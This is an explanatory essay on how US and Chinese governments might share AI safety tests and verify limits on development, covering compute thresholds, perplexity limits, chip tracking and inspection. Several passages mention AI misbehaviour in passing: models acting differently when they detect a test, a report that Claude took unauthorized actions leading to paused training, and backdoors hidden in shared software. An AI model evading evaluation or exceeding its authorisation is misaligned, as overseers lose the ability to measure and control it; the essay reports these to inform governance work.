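The joint exercises have changed how the institutes work. The institutes agreed on prompts earlier, added a second AI grader and wrote down what they had learned about settings. There is no public sign that a developer delayed or changed a model because of a joint exercise. Most of the models tested were open ones that developers had already released, and the reports on languages and agents did not disclose which model got which score.

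Private testing by individual governments has had more effect. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The flaws exposed OpenAI's own customers, so it had a good reason to act. This shows that developers will respond to useful findings, but not that they would accept a common limit on what they can release.

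The closest thing to a focal point is the set of public tests that developers in both countries use to advertise their models. DeepSeek and OpenAI both publish scores on the same graduate-level science questions, without any agreement between their governments, because customers want to compare the models. The incentives to adopt common tests of how dangerous models are are much weaker, because developers have less reason to advertise how well a model can help with an attack, and governments have good reason to keep the best questions secret.

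There are several standards for dangerous abilities, but none has a threshold that both the US and Chinese governments recognise. The network has a shared method that does not include China, and Chinese institutes have thresholds that no other government has adopted. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would let the two governments compare these standards directly.

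## Whether a shared test could hold between rivals

If Washington and Beijing exchange testing practices, each will have to decide what it can safely show the other. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four risks of cooperation. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival's laboratories more than one's own, leak secrets, or give a hostile partner a way to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

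They then assessed four kinds of joint work against these risks, and judged that rivals could share verification research and protocol writing more easily than infrastructure or evaluations. Verification mostly confirms what a developer already claims. A method for proving how much computing power went into a model doesn't show anyone how to build a better one, and the two sides can agree in advance how much the method reveals. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, similarly limits those aircraft to certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Protocols record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models to draft one.

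Infrastructure is riskier because it serves many purposes. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a harmful system, and either partner could tamper with it. Evaluations are risky because the methods that get the best performance from a model in a test can also improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress.

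These ratings are expert judgements about risk, which Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh against the benefits of each kind of work. A shared test would also fall into two of their categories, because its rules for logging a test and counting attempts are a protocol and its tasks are an evaluation. Two governments could share the rules without sharing their tasks.

### A test exchange, step by step

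When two governments plan a shared test of their newest models, even the choice of which danger to test for can reveal something about them. A government that asked for tests of attacks on power grids might reveal that it was worried about its own, and Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating such a risk can require detailed knowledge of a country's networks. Whether the models could help terrorists make a biological weapon is an easier subject, because neither government has to describe its own defences to agree that it wants to prevent that.

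Next, someone has to write the tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Because a full set of realistic steps comes close to instructions for an attack, each government could write its own tasks and tell the other only what kinds of step they cover.

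They would then need to check that their two secret tests measure the same thing. Each could run its test on the same five open-weight models and compare the results, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both measured the same nuclear explosions in 1988. Two unrelated tests would put five models in the same order less than 1 per cent of the time. But a model that is better at everything will do well on almost any test, so the set should include some that are strong in general but weak in biology.

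Rivals would have to agree on test settings, because the International Network found in its exercises that instructions and software can change a score by several points. Laboratories may refuse to share their best ways of drawing out a model's abilities. They could agree on a common minimum of tools, time and attempts, then let each laboratory add its own methods and report only the higher score. A government might still suspect its rival of holding back to get a low score. An outside tester with its own methods would make holding back harder.

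Who runs the test also matters. Washington would not let Chinese testers handle an unreleased American model, because they might steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the developer ran the test itself, Beijing would wonder whether the developer had used a weaker version. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to get better at detecting tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

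A detailed report could show a rival where a model is strongest. The simplest remedy is to report only whether the model scored above or below the agreed line, and the test settings used. Errors near the line then become important. If the line is 50 per cent on a test of 60 tasks, a model that would solve 55 per cent of all such tasks has nearly a one in five chance of scoring below the line on a single run. The governments would need more tasks, or an agreed margin within which they run the test again.

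Acting on the result is the hardest step to confirm from outside. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. But it notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. That gives the claim some weight and suggests that governments could make such statements more believable by punishing their own firms for false ones, though Beijing would still have to trust an American regulator to do so.

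### Proving which model was tested

To prove that it had not swapped models, a developer could first publish a fingerprint of the tested model, a short code calculated from its weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. A matching fingerprint shows that two files are identical, but not which file a data centre is running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a check that outputs came from the model the developer declared. Inspectors could take a random sample of the answers customers received and rerun the requests on a computer both sides trust. If a company used a different model for 1 per cent of its answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The check is not ready to use, because chips doing the same calculation can give slightly different results, and inspectors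 need a way to tell these differences from those caused by using another model.

None of this would reveal a model the developer never declared. To find one, Baker and colleagues propose accounting for all the computing power in known data centres and checking for hidden ones. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. If its declared work adds up to 7.5 million, inspectors would have to ask what the other 1.5 million were used for. An Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the missing time would allow about 5 × 10^25 calculations, enough to train a strong model. Power meters could help show whether the chips were idle.

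Outsiders working within a company could see more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices and report incidents.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how a shared test might work. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it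 risked giving others a roadmap to go faster.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so an American reader can judge how far to trust it. A Chinese official would have to rely on an American non-profit's reading of evidence that Beijing could not see. Both governments would more easily accept evaluators from a third country, though the laboratories might show them less.

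### A line drawn by computing power

A limit on development would need a line that both sides recognise. The easiest line to state is a threshold for the number of calculations used to train a model. The usual figure is 10^26, which Anthropic called a starting point for regulation when it supported a California AI safety bill. This figure resembles one of Schelling's focal points because it is a round number with a precedent.

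The training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is also out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than this. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that some of these models advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, even though it expects this to cover more of its own models than its competitors'.

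The disclosure does not show that the strongest models take little compute to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, another user replied that the figure was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. A threshold at that level might still catch the biggest projects while missing many capable models.

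Lowering the line would cover more of the dangerous models but make it much harder to police, because a model above the line could be hidden in many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, a site of that size would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 calculations but only 29 days to reach 10^25. A site a tenth as large, which satellites might well miss, could reach the lower figure in under ten months.

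### A line drawn by what a model can do

A capability threshold, such as a maximum score on a hacking test, applies directly to the abilities governments fear, and it covers efficient models as well as expensive ones. But a capability test requires access to the model and agreement on every test setting, whereas inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from chips and electricity use alone. The tests also become outdated quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

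OpenAI has proposed a measure that falls between the two. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, where strong abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared. Pachocki did not give a first limit or a date, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

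Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Developers then improve a model through reinforcement learning, or practice by trial and error, which can make it much more capable without changing the score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with an index of general ability on which higher is better:

| Model | Perplexity score | Ability index |
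|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four.

Developers could also manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a starting point, and think a third party could easily provide a common set of texts to score every laboratory's models.

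Two governments would probably do best to use computing power to decide which models need testing, and capability tests to decide what happens next. The compute threshold would only have to be low enough to include the models that could be dangerous. A developer that found a way to train a dangerous model below the threshold would escape both checks, so the governments would have to keep revising it and renegotiate each time.

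### What verification can do so far

Most verification research from 2025 and 2026 consists of designs and feasibility studies. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Any one of the six could in principle verify an agreement alone if it were fully developed. But Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

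Governments could begin inspecting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable but hard to expand, because it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits are not yet feasible. They would add short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips themselves, since finding secret data centres looks difficult. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one way to do this, by timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a chip's owner can delay its reply but not speed it up, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds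 must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

This method shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. The paper suggests that enforcing American export controls would be a good way to test methods that could later support an international agreement. That may be true technically, but Beijing would first encounter these tools as part of a policy it regards as an attempt to hold China back.

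Koopmanschap and Barten examined which parts of an inspection system would fail first as dangerous models became cheaper to train. They expect that governments could still track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them, and monitor known chip sites. Finding chips that already exist is the weak point. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had found the data centres housing only 15 per cent. That project looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. The analysis leaves out legal and political obstacles.

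A ban on certain kinds of research would be harder still to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects an agreement to cover large clusters but warns that violators could use small secret ones. It adds that it is hard to define which improvements in training data a ban should cover.

### Three agreements, three levels of difficulty

The two governments have discussed or could discuss three kinds of agreement. They differ in what a government would gain by breaking them and in how soon the other would find out:

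| Agreement | Gain from breaking it | How the other side would find out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI incidents | Avoids embarrassment or blame | It may be the victim | A shared definition and a contact on each side |
| Exchange of test methods | Learns without giving anything useful | It can try the methods itself | Small steps, each in return for another |
| Limit on development | A possible lasting lead | Only by monitoring chips, sites and unreleased models | Verification and penalties |

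Getting rivals to notify each other of AI incidents is mainly a coordination problem. Bucknall and colleagues see a common definition of an AI incident, and rules on what to report and to whom, as suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. A focal point could supply the definition, and a government that ignored the reporting channel would lose the warnings it received in return.

The arrangement is most likely to fail at the company that notices the incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its pauses only after the incidents that led to them, and that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A foreign government waiting for a warning would need it much sooner, so the domestic reporting rules that Triolo called for would have to include deadlines and fines.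 Each government could enforce those rules at home without the other's permission.

An exchange of test methods is also mostly a coordination problem, though each government has some concern that the other will learn more. If one handed over a useless method, the other could discover this by trying it on a public model and then stop sharing, and neither would have lost much. A focal point can therefore support this agreement without inspectors, as long as the exchange covers protocols and not the most sensitive tasks. But a focal point cannot make either government act on a bad result.

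A limit on AI development would have to be enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require governments to accept continuous monitoring of the chips at declared sites, including by on-site inspectors. If the inspectors could not be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

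The temptation to break such a limit could grow the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues point out that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using on larger models. A developer that broke the limit could use all these methods at once. In Fearon's model, the more one side can gain by cheating, the sooner the other has to notice a breach. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on training methods, the kind of restriction inspectors are least able to check.

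Penalties are scarcer than proposals for inspection. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed an accord on AI safety that Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A moral commitment may be enough for promises the companies want to keep anyway. Under a limit between rival states, refusing to admit inspectors could itself count as a violation, as it can in nuclear inspections, so that neither side could gain by keeping them out. Beyond that, the main penalty available is for the other side to resume racing, which deters cheating only if that side can still catch up.
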